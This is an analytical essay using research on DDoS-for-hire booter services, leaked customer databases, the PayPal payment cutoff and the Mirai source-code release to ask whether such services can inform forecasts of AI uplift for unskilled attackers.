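# What booter-service markets reveal about AI deskilling offensive capability

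## What booter services are and how they lowered the skill needed to attack

A booter is a website that sells denial-of-service attacks on demand. The customer opens an account, pays for a subscription, types in the target's internet address and presses a button, and the target's connection stops working for a few minutes. The name comes from online gaming, where "booting" an opponent means knocking them out of the match. Operators tend to prefer "stresser", which makes the illegal trade sound lawful because website owners do run stress tests on their own servers. *Exploring the provision of online booter services* (Hutchings and Clayton, 2016) lists criminal statutes in the United States, Britain and Australia that cover both sellers and buyers, with prison terms of up to ten years in Britain and Australia.

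Booters have existed since at least 2005, and researchers have spent more than a decade counting their attacks, customers and closures. This makes them one of the better records of what happens after an attack that once took skill becomes something a schoolchild can buy. The record is now relevant to AI because booters opened one kind of attack to novices, people who could not carry it out unaided. Systems that write code and explain hacking techniques might give novices a trained attacker's abilities for many kinds.

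### Before booters

A denial-of-service attack floods a connection or website with traffic until it stops working. The attacker steals nothing, and the target usually recovers once the flood ends. When the traffic comes from many machines at once, the attack is called a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack. One ordinary computer seldom sends enough traffic to overwhelm a target, so the attacker needs a way to generate more.

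Volunteers can supply the volume of traffic an attack needs. In the protests that made the Anonymous movement famous, people around the world used their own computers to flood the same website, as a kind of digital sit-in. In *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, Collier, Clayton and colleagues describe how splinter groups then replaced the volunteers with botnets, networks of infected computers that an attacker controls remotely. A botnet's owner needs malware that antivirus programs miss, a way to spread it, a server to issue commands, and a steady supply of newly infected computers to replace those that drop out.

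Reflection attacks, the type most typical of booters, get their volume from third-party servers, called reflectors, that will answer anyone. The attacker sends them small requests with a forged sender address, so the replies go to the victim. The replies are often ten to twenty times the size of the requests, according to Hutchings and Clayton, and a single server sending requests to many reflectors can overwhelm several victims at once. The attacker doesn't need to infect any machines, but does need a current list of servers that will respond, which means scanning the internet, and a machine on a network that lets out traffic with forged sender addresses.

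The skill barrier, meaning the knowledge and practice a person needs to carry out an attack, was never very high by the standards of professional hacking, but it was high enough to keep out a fourteen-year-old who had just lost a game. Equipment and nerve mattered too. According to Collier and colleagues, the early booter customers were people who either lacked the skill to manage a botnet or were unwilling to take the risk.

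### What the customer buys

*Stress Testing the Booters* (Karami, Park and McCoy, 2015) describes how a booter attack works. The customer finds the site through a search engine or a hacking forum, buys a subscription and fills in a web form. The website passes the request to one of the booter's attack servers, usually a rented machine with a fast connection. That server sends forged requests to a stored list of reflectors, which send their replies to the victim. The customer sees none of the steps after the web form. According to *Exploring and Estimating the Revenues of Cybercrime-As-Service Providers* (Smirnova and Holt, 2024), the customer only has to find a provider, register, pay and know the target's address, and of these only knowing the address has anything to do with attacking.

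The subscription covers the rest, including knowledge of attack methods. The operator chooses which methods to offer and replaces them when server owners patch the machines that the old ones relied on. The operator also provides the servers, which number in the dozens for the largest booters, and keeps them online. Operators took payment by PayPal in the early years and later mostly by cryptocurrency, and they run a ticket system or live chat for customers whose payments have gone missing or who cannot work the form. Booters also buy DDoS protection from commercial security firms, because rival booters attack them.

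A booter subscription typically costs $10 to $20 a month for attacks big enough to disrupt a home connection or a website without specialist protection, according to *Booting the Booters* by Collier, Thomas and colleagues. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) puts unlimited monthly use at around $20 and entry prices at a few dollars. Hutchings and Clayton compared the cheapest subscriptions at 62 booters in 2014 and found a median price of $4 and a low of 19 cents. Customers who pay more get longer attacks and can run several at once, and Karami and colleagues saw monthly prices as high as $300.

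The expensive plans deliver only part of the power they advertise. Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019), in *DDoS Hide & Seek*, bought attacks from four booters and aimed them at their own equipment. One booter charged $19.83 for its basic plan and $178.84 for a premium plan that promised 80 to 100 gigabits per second. The premium attack peaked at about 20, and it used the same reflectors as the basic plan but sent requests faster. The basic plans averaged around 1.4 gigabits per second and peaked at 7, still more than most home lines can carry.

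Customers mostly attack home internet connections. Figures cited in *Booting the Booters*, by Collier and colleagues, put home users at 71 percent of victims in France, 89 percent in Germany and the United States, and 98 percent in Britain. Game servers are the other common target. Six operators who gave Hutchings and Clayton a breakdown of their targets attributed, on average, 40 percent of attacks to individual users or organisations and 37 percent to game servers, but their answers varied so widely (from 5 to 97 percent for game servers) that the averages are not very informative. Vu and colleagues also describe teenagers who take down their schools' online exams.

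The attacks are short, commonly five to ten minutes, though some booters run longer ones. The average at one busy service in the winter of 2014–15 was 27 minutes. A few minutes is enough to win a match or disrupt an exam, so an entry-level plan that allows ten minutes against one target at a time covers most of what customers seem to want.

### Where the work went

Booters moved the work of running attacks from the attacker to the operator without making it any simpler. The operator had to scan for reflectors, rent servers, find a new host when the old one objected, and chase payments. Collier and colleagues interviewed people running booters, read their forum posts and chat channels, and found that most of this work is dull. One former provider, who quit after almost a year, said that building the website was easy but "providing the power to run it is the tricky part". He spent his days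 testing lists of reflectors every few hours and throwing most of them out. Another provider was happier, saying "I can sit in my chair, smoke weed and still make money."

Both accounts are probably honest. Only thirteen operators answered the survey by Hutchings and Clayton, a quarter of the sites that received an invitation. The ten who gave their hours reported between one and 400 hours of upkeep a month, with a mean of 112. Most operators were students, and nearly all were between 16 and 24. Seven of ten rated their technical ability as advanced, yet one had paid someone $40 to write his website, and another had started by renting his attack capacity.

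New booters commonly resell the capacity of established ones, because the hard part of the business is running servers that hosts keep shutting down, and few competent people will do it. "70% of my power comes from other sites", one provider told Collier and colleagues. Traffic to booters that police have closed shows the same pattern. After police seized dozens of booter domains from December 2022 onwards, software elsewhere kept sending automated attack orders to the dead addresses, and Vu and colleagues found that ten booters had received 97 percent of those orders. They could not identify the senders, and some may have been heavy customers rather than resellers. Still, this concentration fits with what happened in April 2018, when the seizure of one large booter coincided with the disappearance of several small ones.

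A typical small booter is therefore a shop front. Its customers need no skill and its owner may need little, because both depend on a handful of skilled server managers. When one of these managers gets bored and leaves, the booter's reputation can collapse quickly.

This way of organising crime, in which specialists run the tools and customers rent the result, is called cybercrime as a service. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) gives its general history. Skilled people first sold tools to less skilled ones. The tools were hard to use, so sellers ended up providing a lot of help, and in time it became more profitable to keep the tool and sell its use. For example, copies of the banking malware Zeus sold for several thousand dollars until its source code leaked and it became free. Unskilled users still could not set it up, so a market appeared for people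 who would configure and maintain it for a monthly fee.

Booter services have a deskilling effect on attacks, which means they let customers with little skill do what used to require a lot. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how industrialised cybercrime recruits law-abiding citizens* compares this to an assembly line, where a person who performs one small step needs less skill to take part. Writers on AI also use "deskilling" for a separate problem that affects defenders. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), it refers to security professionals relying on AI until they can no longer manage without it.

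### How researchers count

Five sources supply nearly all the numbers on booters, and each has a blind spot.

Leaked databases are the most detailed source because they list each of a booter's accounts, payments and attacks, but they exist for only a few services. Honeypot data come from decoy servers that researchers set up to look like usable reflectors. A decoy records the victim's address without forwarding the attack traffic, so the data identify victims but not the customers who ordered the attacks. Decoys also miss attacks that do not use reflection, and some that do. When Collier and colleagues compared honeypot data with the log of a booter that police had closed, they found that the decoys had caught 97 percent of the attacks in three common reflection types but only a third of the booter's attacks overall.

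Network operators' traffic data, such as the records Kopp and colleagues obtained from an internet exchange point and two internet providers, show the floods but not which of them came from booters. Self-reported counts are the running totals that about three-quarters of booters publish on their own websites. These are advertising, and one booter started its counter at 150,000. But the larger services' totals behave statistically like real counts and fall at the same times as the honeypot data, so researchers treat them as usable. The last source is visits to seized sites. When police take over a booter's domain name, they can point it at a warning page that logs visitors. Vu and colleagues recorded 2.7 million such visits, nearly a third of them from bots.

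### The argument from booters to AI

Booters may help us learn about AI's potential uplift, the usual term for how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the tools available without it.

1. Booters removed a skill barrier, so that people who could not have mounted a DDoS attack were able to order one.
2. Researchers measured the attacks that followed and, through leaked records, the people who ordered them.
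3. AI systems also remove skill barriers.
4. So the booter record may inform forecasts of what unskilled people will do with AI.

The first premise is the safest, but booters removed the cost of equipment, the tedium and much of the sense of risk along with the need for skill. Many customers wrongly believe that using a booter is legal, and they can easily feel that the operator is the attacker. The lower skill requirement therefore can't fully explain any rise in attacks that booters caused.

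The second premise is true, but the data cover the wrong years. Booters were on sale by 2005, while the Cambridge honeypots, which supply the longest series of attack counts, date from 2014, and the leaked databases begin only a little earlier. None of the five sources reaches back to a time before booters, so nobody can make the comparison forecasters would most like to see, between attack counts before and after booters lowered the skill barrier. There is much better evidence on the reverse case, in which police, payment firms or forum owners made booters harder to find or use and researchers tracked how attack counts changed.

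The third premise faces the most direct challenge. Hughes and colleagues searched a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels and found little sign that generative AI was helping unskilled people overcome the barrier to carrying out attacks. Novices got more use out of ready-made scripts. Uplift is measured against what novices could already get, which helps explain this result. Someone can already pay $10 to knock a rival offline, so AI has very little to add. This reasoning applies only to attacks that people can already buy. The posts also predate the models released since the spring of 2026, so the finding may no longer hold.

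Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion follows only if AI lowers the barrier in roughly the way a booter does. A booter delivers a finished attack, while a chatbot gives advice that the user must still act on. An AI agent that carries out the whole task is much closer to a booter. A booter also has an operator, who can refuse a job (one provider told customers that schools were off limits) and whom the police can arrest. A company that hosts an AI model is in a comparable position, but an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, has no such operator.

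Skill may have been only part of the barrier to begin with. *Silicon den*, by Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, analyses cybercrimes as start-up businesses. In its framework, a crime's growth depends on the barriers to entry, but also on the infrastructure it needs to get going and the factors that stop it from scaling up. DDoS is unusually simple in these respects because the customer has what he paid for as soon as the target goes offline, whereas a thief who gets into someone's bank account still has to move the money out.

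## Who bought attacks: leaked customer records and the loss of PayPal

Hackers have stolen many booters' customer databases and posted them online. Researchers can use them to count how many people signed up, how many paid and how many launched an attack.

Those three numbers differ widely, so the terms need defining. A user has an account, a customer has paid something, and an attacker has launched at least one attack. Curated Intelligence's *Analyzing DDoS-as-a-Service customer databases* (2023) reports that researchers used much the same division for a database that leaked in March 2022.

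### Accounts, customers and attackers

The first booter database to be studied closely came from twBooter, a small service that drew attention in early 2013 for attacks on the technology site Ars Technica and the blog of cybercrime journalist Brian Krebs. In *Rent to Pwn*, Karami and McCoy (2013) analysed 52 days of its records. Its 312 clients, 277 of them active subscribers, ordered 48,844 attacks on 11,174 victims. Karami and McCoy estimated the service's income at $7,727 a month.

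They sorted customers by the longest attack that each subscription allowed. The biggest group, 180 people they labelled gamers, could attack for up to ten minutes at a time, while 41 website attackers could attack for one to two hours. Another eight had privileges not offered at sign-up, and some of their attacks ran for days. Gamers and website attackers averaged 13 attacks a day and the privileged users 16. These averages must leave out idle days, because the overall total comes to only three or four attacks a day per subscriber. The groups differed far more in total attack time, which came to about an hour a day for a gamer, 14 hours for a website attacker and 105 hours for a privileged user, who must have run many attacks at once. If the groups were active on equally many days, those eight people accounted for about half of the attack time.

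Karami and McCoy also visited the 100 websites that had spent longest under attack, and the overwhelming majority were game servers or game forums. The exceptions included two Indian government websites and the Los Angeles police website, which two customers attacked for a combined 142 hours.

The share of twBooter's users who paid is uncertain. In *Inside Booters* (2015), Santanna, Durban and colleagues examined the same database and found payments from only 80 of the 312 accounts, and only 26 of those 80 had launched an attack. They counted 277 attackers, the same number that Karami and McCoy count as subscribers. The paying share is therefore about nine in ten by Karami and McCoy's subscriber count, or one in four by the payment records. Some users had free access through promotions, but Santanna and colleagues think it more likely that payment records are missing.

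The sample covered 15 booters and about 108,000 attacks, four-fifths of them at two services. Ten of the databases had usable account and payment tables, which together list 6,306 users. Of these, 1,040 (16 percent) had a recorded payment and 935 (15 percent) had launched an attack. The share who had paid ranged from 2 percent at one booter to 35 percent at another. More than half of the customers had paid $5 or less, and few had paid twice.

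Karami and colleagues compiled similar figures for three larger services. For Asylum and Lizard Stresser, which have since closed, they used leaked databases. The third service, vDOS, displayed on its website who was logged in and which attacks were running, so they copied that information every ten minutes for eight weeks. The table compares these services with twBooter. The last column is attacks divided by paying customers, which is not a rate because the periods differ.

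| Booter | Period | Users | Paying customers | Attacks | Attacks per paying customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| twBooter | 52 days, 2013 | 312 | 277 (89%, disputed) | 48,844 | 176 |
| Asylum | 18 months, 2011–13 | 26,075 | 3,963 (15%) | 483,373 | 122 |
| Lizard Stresser | two weeks, 2014–15 | 12,935 | 176 (1%) | 15,998 | 91 |
| vDOS | eight weeks, 2014–15 | 11,975 | 2,779 (23%) | 138,010 | 50 |

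The vDOS share is probably too high, because its 11,975 users are only those who logged in during those weeks, which leaves out most people who had already opened an account and lost interest. Lizard Stresser's share is low partly because heavy press coverage around its launch attracted curious people, and partly because it accepted only Bitcoin.

A small minority launched most of the attacks. The median attacker in the 15 databases launched 17 attacks, a quarter launched more than 50, and only 6 percent launched just one. The average at the ten booters with full tables was 73, or about 30 without twBooter. A few very busy accounts raised both averages well above the median. One user launched 2,308 attacks in about eight days.

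The busy accounts also took more care to hide who was using them. At one booter, 141 of the 599 users with login records had connected from three or more internet addresses, and they launched three-quarters of the attacks that Santanna and colleagues could link to an address. A user with several addresses may have been using a proxy (a server that relays traffic and hides where it came from), or may just have connected from home, school and a phone. But seven twBooter users who logged in at least once through Tor, a network built for anonymity, averaged 514 attacks each, about three times the service's average.

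The exact percentages are approximate because the databases are not fully reliable. Some owners deleted records, and two of the 15 booters shared 90 identical entries and had logged attacks months before their websites existed, presumably because someone had copied an older booter's database. But at so many services most users only look around and a small group launches most of the attacks that missing records are unlikely to explain the pattern. This matters for forecasts about AI because the number of people who gain the ability to attack is a poor guide to the number of attacks.

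### vDOS as a business

The best-documented booter is vDOS, which Brian Krebs's news site, Krebs on Security (2017), described as perhaps the most successful of all time. A hacker broke into vDOS in 2016 and gave its database to Krebs. Within hours of his article that September, Israeli police arrested two 18-year-olds on suspicion of running the service, and a British court later sentenced a 19-year-old for offences connected with it.

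The leaked vDOS database held tens of thousands of users, more than 150,000 attacks and about $600,000 in revenue over two years. *Booted*, a 2017 workshop paper by Brunt, Pandey and McCoy, reported 915,000 attacks with a combined length of 48 years. The two counts are compatible because the leaked attack log covers only twelve weeks from May to July 2016, and Brunt and colleagues had also collected data from the vDOS website while it was running.

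Customers paid up front for packages priced from $5 to $300, depending partly on how many seconds of attack they wanted. Running costs were so low that nearly all the income was profit. Karami and colleagues had estimated that vDOS took in $52,773 during the eight weeks they watched it. That is exactly $18.99 per paying customer, the price of the cheapest monthly plan, so the estimate is a minimum. The leaked payments confirm that vDOS earned more, with income peaking above $42,000 a month in mid-2015.

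vDOS also sold wholesale. The Register (2016), drawing on Krebs's reporting, described a large number of other booters that seemed to depend entirely on its capacity. Some of the heaviest "customers" may therefore have been resellers. The owners also set limits. vDOS refused attacks on Israeli websites, most likely so that the police at home would leave it alone.

### From customer to operator

Many people who ran booters had bought attacks first. Hutchings and Clayton found this among the operators they questioned in 2014, and Vu and colleagues also describe customers becoming operators. Karami and McCoy found forum posts indicating that many booters ran on leaked or stolen code, so a newcomer could easily put up a copied website and rent attack capacity from a bigger service. According to Collier and colleagues, the operators questioned in 2014 were not worried that the police might act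 against them.

This path matters for AI because a tool that does the work for novices could still lead some of them to learn to do it themselves. Very few booter customers became operators. Vu and colleagues tracked 207 booters over two years, while vDOS alone had tens of thousands of users, so the proportion would be tiny even if every operator had started as a customer. Those few could still be important, because the market depends on so few skilled operators that an occasional recruit is enough to replace those who quit. None of these studies followed individual customers over time, so nobody knows whether buying attacks taught people anything or whether those who became operators were already interested in the technology.

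### Visitors to the seized sites

More recent data on customers come from Vu and colleagues, who logged visits to the booter websites that police seized in December 2022 and May 2023. Excluding bots and automated orders, there were about 1.8 million visits from 653,107 distinct internet addresses.

Three-quarters of the addresses appeared at only one booter. About 78 percent of visits came from PCs, 20 percent from mobile phones and the rest from tablets. The researchers detected a proxy or similar service in only about 2 percent of sessions, and no sessions came through Tor. By comparison, more than 60 percent of transactions at cryptocurrency mixers, which blend people's coins to hide their origin, go through anonymising connections.

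Hiding an IP address is one of the first precautions online criminals learn, and it costs little or nothing. Skipping it can lead to a police visit or arrest. In 2015, after Lizard Stresser's database leaked, British police arrested six people who had bought attacks from the service and visited about 50 others who had registered there. *Taking Down Booters*, a post on the Cambridge researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, concludes that typical customers are young, fairly inexperienced and barely aware of operational security, the habits that keep offenders from being identified. Their preference for PCs fits desktop gaming culture, which points to their age and hobbies more than to their skill.

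Not using a proxy is reasonable but imperfect evidence that a visitor lacked skill. Many customers believe booters are legal, and even a skilled person who believes this has no reason to hide. The visitors also used Firefox at about five times the global rate, so they were probably not a cross-section of the public. The warning page may have missed the more committed customers. Booters announced their new addresses on Telegram, so regulars who followed their channels could go straight to the replacement sites, while casual or curious visitors kept turning up at the old ones. Nearly half of the sessions ended after a single request.

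Counting people by internet address can overstate or understate their number. A home connection's address can change from week to week, and a phone gets a new one whenever it joins another network, so one person can be counted several times. Everyone in a school or household may also share an address and be counted once. The 289 accounts with login records in the twBooter leak used at least 705 addresses. At that ratio, the 653,107 addresses would belong to fewer than 270,000 people, though the real number could be higher because twBooter's customers were unusually active and one-time visitors would have used only one address each.

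Changing addresses also distort the three-quarters figure. A customer who tried one booter from home and another from his phone counts as two people who each knew a single booter, so the true share of customers who knew more than one booter is probably above a quarter, unless shared addresses cancel the effect.

### How PayPal cut booters off

Some early booters relied almost entirely on PayPal. Asylum took 99.4 percent of its revenue that way. In 2014 Karami and colleagues worked with PayPal and the FBI to see what booters would do without it. Their software started a purchase at each of 60 booters and recorded the PayPal account that would receive the money, without completing the payment. After about six weeks, they began reporting the accounts to PayPal, which investigated and restricted them and also looked for other booter accounts itself. The owner of a restricted account cannot withdraw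 or spend its balance, so operators lost that money as well as their means of taking payment.

To measure the effect, the researchers followed 23 booters that had been able to take PayPal at least half the time before the reports began. The average life of a booter's PayPal account fell from about eight days to about three. The share of booters able to take PayPal on a given day had been 70 to 80 percent. It dropped to about half within a day or two, sank as low as 10 percent and then stayed between 10 and 30 percent. Seven of the 23 booters closed.

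The others looked for workarounds. One operator went through 22 new accounts, which lasted less than two days on average. Some sent customers through an intermediate website, which made it harder for PayPal to see where a payment came from. Others took PayPal only through support tickets, which drove away people who wanted instant access. Most added Bitcoin, with links to sites that sold it. According to Krebs on Security (2015), the researchers found that this dramatically cut the number of active customers. The operators' behaviour supports that finding, since they kept opening PayPal accounts even after losing the money in earlier ones. However, the observation ended in late July 2014, about seven weeks after the reports started, and Karami and colleagues doubted they could say anything about the longer term.

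The vDOS database covers the longer-term effects of losing PayPal. The service's PayPal problems began to reduce its income around the middle of August 2015. PayPal income that month was $12,458 (44 percent) below its average for the previous five months, while Bitcoin income rose by $6,360 (71 percent), making up about half of the loss. From September the owners tried other card payment processors, which brought in $18,167 in the first month but only $1,700 by June 2016, probably because the processors kept finding out what the payments were for. By July 2016 vDOS took only Bitcoin. Monthly revenue had fallen from over $42,000 to just over $20,000, and monthly attacks from just under 100,000 to just under 60,000.

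An anonymous commenter on the 2017 Krebs article, posting as "Booter Extraordinare", disputed that vDOS had lost anything. The commenter said PayPal had always frozen so much of the money that less than half reached the owners, so a month with $20,000 in Bitcoin was better than one with $40,000 in PayPal. That may be right about profit, and Collier and colleagues think vDOS probably remained profitable until the arrests, but it doesn't explain the fall in attacks.

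### Where the PayPal customers went

Brunt and colleagues found that only 11 percent of vDOS customers who had paid by PayPal switched to Bitcoin. Pandey, Brunt and McCoy (2017) report in *Undermining Cybercrime* that users who had paid by any regulated method were similarly reluctant to switch.

The loss of PayPal is the nearest thing in the booter record to an experiment in which someone put a small skill barrier back. The attacks and the website stayed the same, and the prices presumably stayed similar, but customers now had to learn how to buy and send Bitcoin, which might take an afternoon. Lizard Stresser's customers met the same obstacle. Of its 225 support tickets, 42 were requests to pay by PayPal, and one would-be attacker wrote "I want to pay via paypal real bad". Skill was only part of the obstacle, though. PayPal customers could use a card they already had and could hope to dispute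 a bad purchase, and some may have been too young to buy Bitcoin from a reputable seller.

The 11 percent figure also overstates the effect of the payment change, because many of those customers would have left anyway. In the 15 databases that Santanna and colleagues studied, few people paid twice even when nothing had interfered with payments, although deleted records may make repeat customers look rarer than they were. Isolating the effect would require the renewal rate among PayPal customers in an ordinary period, which none of these studies reports. The revenue figures are better evidence because income from both new customers and renewals fell.

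The remaining customers seem to have been the more valuable ones. Bitcoin income at vDOS was about $9,000 a month before August 2015 and roughly twice that a year later. The increase was far more than the 11 percent of PayPal customers who switched would have added if they had been typical customers. Either they were heavy spenders, including resellers, or Bitcoin users arrived from elsewhere. vDOS also kept about 60 percent of its attacks after losing nearly nine in ten of its PayPal customers, which suggests that most of those who left had attacked little.

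It is harder to establish whether the lost customers gave up attacking. Krebs on Security reported that most of them "simply went away and never came back", but the vDOS database could show only that they did not return to vDOS, not whether they moved to another booter. Other booters were available, and as many as 30 percent of those that Karami and colleagues followed could still take PayPal on a given day. At least some customers knew where to look, since a quarter of the addresses recorded at the seized sites years later had visited more than one booter.

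Customers looking for another booter would often have met the same problem, because PayPal was closing accounts across the whole market. One complained on a forum that he usually couldn't buy because "their PayPal has a problem". Total attack counts might have shown whether customers moved to other booters, but Collier and colleagues modelled the honeypot data only from June 2016. They describe the counts for the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland as flat until the beginning of 2017. If vDOS's 40,000 lost attacks a month had simply disappeared, the counts might have dipped, so the flat counts suggest that other booters picked up some of the business, though growth elsewhere could equally have hidden a real fall.

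Most likely, occasional customers stopped buying attacks, while the keener ones paid in Bitcoin or tried another booter. Those who quit could make up anywhere from a modest part of the 89 percent to most of it.

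## Free attack code: the release of Mirai in 2016

Losing PayPal made booters slightly harder to use. In the autumn of 2016, weeks after the vDOS arrests, a hacker did roughly the reverse by giving away the complete code for Mirai, a botnet that had just launched one of the largest DDoS attacks on record. Several research teams then measured how people used the code.

### The release

Mirai was a botnet of home routers, security cameras and digital video recorders. Each infected device searched the internet for similar ones, tried a short list of factory-set passwords on them, and waited for attack orders. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) traced the first infections to 1 August 2016. The botnet had nearly 65,000 devices within 20 hours and between 200,000 and 300,000 in September.

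Two of Mirai's makers ran a company that sold DDoS protection to Minecraft servers. According to Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs*, they attacked the servers they offered to protect and also rented out attack time. On 21 September, Mirai hit Brian Krebs's website with 623 gigabits per second, 35 times the average of the 269 attacks the site had faced since 2012.

On 30 September 2016, a user called Anna-senpai posted Mirai's source code on HackForums, where Krebs noticed it a day later, according to Fortune (2016). The files included detailed instructions for setting up a botnet. In a note quoted in SecurityWeek's *Hacker Releases Source Code of IoT Malware Mirai*, Anna-senpai claimed to have made enough money and not to have planned on staying long. Krebs predicted in Krebs on Security's *Source Code for IoT Botnet ‘Mirai’ Released* (2016) that many new botnets would soon flood the internet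 with attacks.

Three weeks later, on 21 October, a Mirai botnet attacked Dyn, a company that helped browsers find the servers behind many large websites. Amazon, Netflix, Twitter and PayPal became hard to reach. This was a different botnet from the one that had attacked Krebs, and Antonakakis and colleagues found no sign that its operator had improved the malware. The other targets that day were mostly game networks, so the attacker was probably targeting PlayStation and disrupted Dyn's other customers by accident. The attack shows how much damage someone could do with the free code, but not whether that person was a novice.

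### How many people ran it

Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 groups of command servers that shared no infrastructure, one of which belonged to the original botnet. There were probably fewer operators than groups. Bursztein, a co-author of the study, points out in the retrospective *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* that some groups kept attacking the same victims, which suggests that one person ran several of them.

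Few of these botnets became large. The researchers estimated their sizes from how often infected devices at one big American internet provider looked up each botnet's servers. The botnet that attacked Dyn peaked at about 61,000 lookups a day, the original at 58,000 and the third largest at 36,000, while the fourth never reached 10,000. Continued work on the code didn't guarantee a large botnet either, since one operator who kept adding new passwords ranked 19th out of 33.

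The internet company Akamai counted attacks by running a program that posed as an infected device and recorded the orders it received. Between 27 September 2016, three days before the release, and the end of February 2017, it logged 15,194 attacks on 5,046 victims, or about 98 a day. The booter vDOS had launched about 2,500 a day during the eight weeks that Karami and colleagues watched it. Akamai's program missed some attacks because it could only monitor command servers whose addresses had turned up in captured malware, but it would have had to miss 24 out of every 25 for Mirai to match vDOS.

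Nobody knows whether the total number of attacks rose after the release. Even a large increase would barely have shown up in honeypot counts, because only 2.8 percent of Mirai's attacks used reflection.

### Running the code and paying for a service

People who downloaded Mirai had to do the work that a booter's operator does for customers, including the constant effort of keeping the botnet running. Whenever an owner restarted an infected device, the restart erased Mirai and the botnet lost the device.

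Griffioen (2022), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence*, used 7,500 decoy devices and a large block of unused internet addresses in early 2018 to measure how much upkeep Mirai botnets needed. Infections on routers lasted about 12 hours on average. The average infected device passed the malware to 1.0033 others before it dropped out, barely enough to sustain the botnets. Even that rate depended on operators constantly seeding new infections from their own servers, and Griffioen concludes that Mirai would have died out without this seeding.

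Not everyone who ran a Mirai botnet was a beginner. One operator was already known for selling hacking services on dark web markets. According to Bursztein, an internet provider in Liberia paid him $10,000 to attack its competitor Lonestar, which became Mirai's most frequent victim. He also tried to add Deutsche Telekom's home routers to his botnet, and a bug in his version of the malware knocked about 900,000 of them offline.

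The paid service brought in far more attackers. The free code produced a few dozen operators at most in its first five months, whereas vDOS alone had thousands of paying customers. But the two routes overlapped. Bursztein infers from the wide variety of victims that booters ran at least some of the largest Mirai botnets, and game servers were common targets, as they are for booters. An unknown number of novices therefore used Mirai by paying someone else to run it. The count of operators omits these customers, although the attack counts include their attacks. The release affected them by giving booter owners a new source of attack power.

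### A limited stock of devices

Anyone could copy Mirai's code, but its operators had to compete for a limited number of vulnerable devices. When Mirai infected a device, it blocked the route it had used to get in and killed any rival malware it found. Other operators therefore could not take over the device until it restarted, when the operators raced to infect it again.

Griffioen found that 88.5 percent of new infections in early 2018 were on previously infected devices, and called the contest for devices "largely a zero-sum game". About 204,000 devices carried some form of Mirai, no more than before the release. They were split among 39 variants, only ten of which appeared on more than 2,000 devices. The two biggest had infected about 75,000 and 62,000. There may have been more operators than variants, because several people could have been running the published code unchanged. Operators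 also attacked each other. In the first five months, 47 of the 484 command servers that Akamai's program monitored were targets of Mirai attacks.

This competition helps explain why a service can supply so many more attackers than free code can. An operator with 100,000 devices can sell ten-minute attacks to thousands of customers, one after another. If each customer downloaded the code instead, they would have to divide the devices, and most would have too few to be a threat. Reflectors are easier to share, because a server that answers one booter's forged requests will answer another's too.

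The number of devices Mirai could infect was limited but not fixed. In late November 2016, operators found a new way into certain routers, and the number of infected devices briefly reached 600,000. Deutsche Telekom soon patched its routers, other providers seem to have cleaned up their networks, and by the end of February 2017 about 100,000 infected devices were left. A later variant called Satori peaked at almost 700,000, according to *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (2025).

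Operators could also avoid competition by looking for devices that nobody else was using. Böck, Sundermann and colleagues (2023), in *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet*, tracked two of Mirai's most successful descendants, Hajime and Mozi, for eight months and found that they shared only 0.8 percent of their internet addresses. The researchers speculate that the operators deliberately exploited different flaws to avoid competing with each other. Most of those flaws had been public for years, so this took more initiative than brilliance. The cap was therefore tightest for operators who only copied others.

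### The botnets of 2025 and 2026

Mirai's descendants now launch attacks about 50 times as large as the one on Krebs. The best known is Aisuru, which appeared in late 2024 and was setting records by mid-2025. In October 2025, its operators used it to start Kimwolf, a variant that could reach devices inside home networks, which routers normally shield. Pulsedive's *The Operations of the Swarm* cites a Cloudflare figure of 31.4 terabits (31,400 gigabits) per second for the pair's largest attack and puts the number of infected devices at one to four million. The growth in devices probably explains only part of the increase in attack size, and faster home connections probably explain much of the rest.

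A handful of people could apparently run all this. In March 2026 American, Canadian and German authorities acted against the Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad botnets, which together had infected more than three million devices. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) attributes more than 200,000 attack orders to Aisuru, 90,000 to JackSkid, 25,000 to Kimwolf and 1,000 to Mossad. The operators sold access to other criminals, so many of the people behind those orders were customers. Krebs on Security (2026) had identified a 22-year-old Canadian as one of Kimwolf's core operators and reported that the other prime suspect was a 15-year-old in Germany. In May the FBI announced the arrest of a Canadian man charged with administering Kimwolf.

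The size of record attacks therefore depends on how many devices a few operators control and how much traffic each device can send, and is a poor guide to how many people are attacking. In July 2026, Tarre (2026) reported in *Arelion says Aisuru drives one third of DDoS traffic* that the Aisuru botnet accounted for about a third of the attack traffic crossing one international network. Very large attacks are also rare. Cloudflare counted just over 930 in half a year, according to Antipov (2026) in *Терабит в секунду — это уже норма* ("A terabit per second is already the norm"), but it handles millions of smaller attacks every quarter.

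The total number of attacks is also a poor guide to the number of attackers, and sources disagree about whether that total is rising or falling. Cloudflare stopped 18.2 million network-layer attacks (floods aimed at a connection rather than a particular web page) in the third quarter of 2026, up 38 percent, according to The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Reports 18.2 Million Network-Layer DDoS Attacks in Q3, Up 38%* (2026). Only weeks earlier, Woollacott (2026), in *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’*, had described attacks as growing more intense while possibly dwindling in number. Each security company sees mainly its own customers, which could explain the disagreement. In Cloudflare's figures, short bursts more than tripled, and one person can order many of these in an evening. One common type of reflection attack also more than tripled, so hijacked devices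 don't account for all of the growth.

The aftermath of the March operation is the best evidence against a firm cap on the number of devices available to botnets. Censys reports that Kimwolf broke up into more than 20 competing botnets. The network equipment company Nokia reports that, over the same period, the number of devices taking part in attacks on a given day rose from about one million to eight or nine million. If the supply had been fixed, the new botnets would have shared the original million. One likely reason for the growth is that the security firm Synthient had publicly disclosed Kimwolf's way into home networks in January, which slowed Kimwolf but also gave other operators a method to copy. Those operators are now competing for the same vulnerable devices, much as the first Mirai copyists did, but with many more devices available.

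### What carries over to open-weight models

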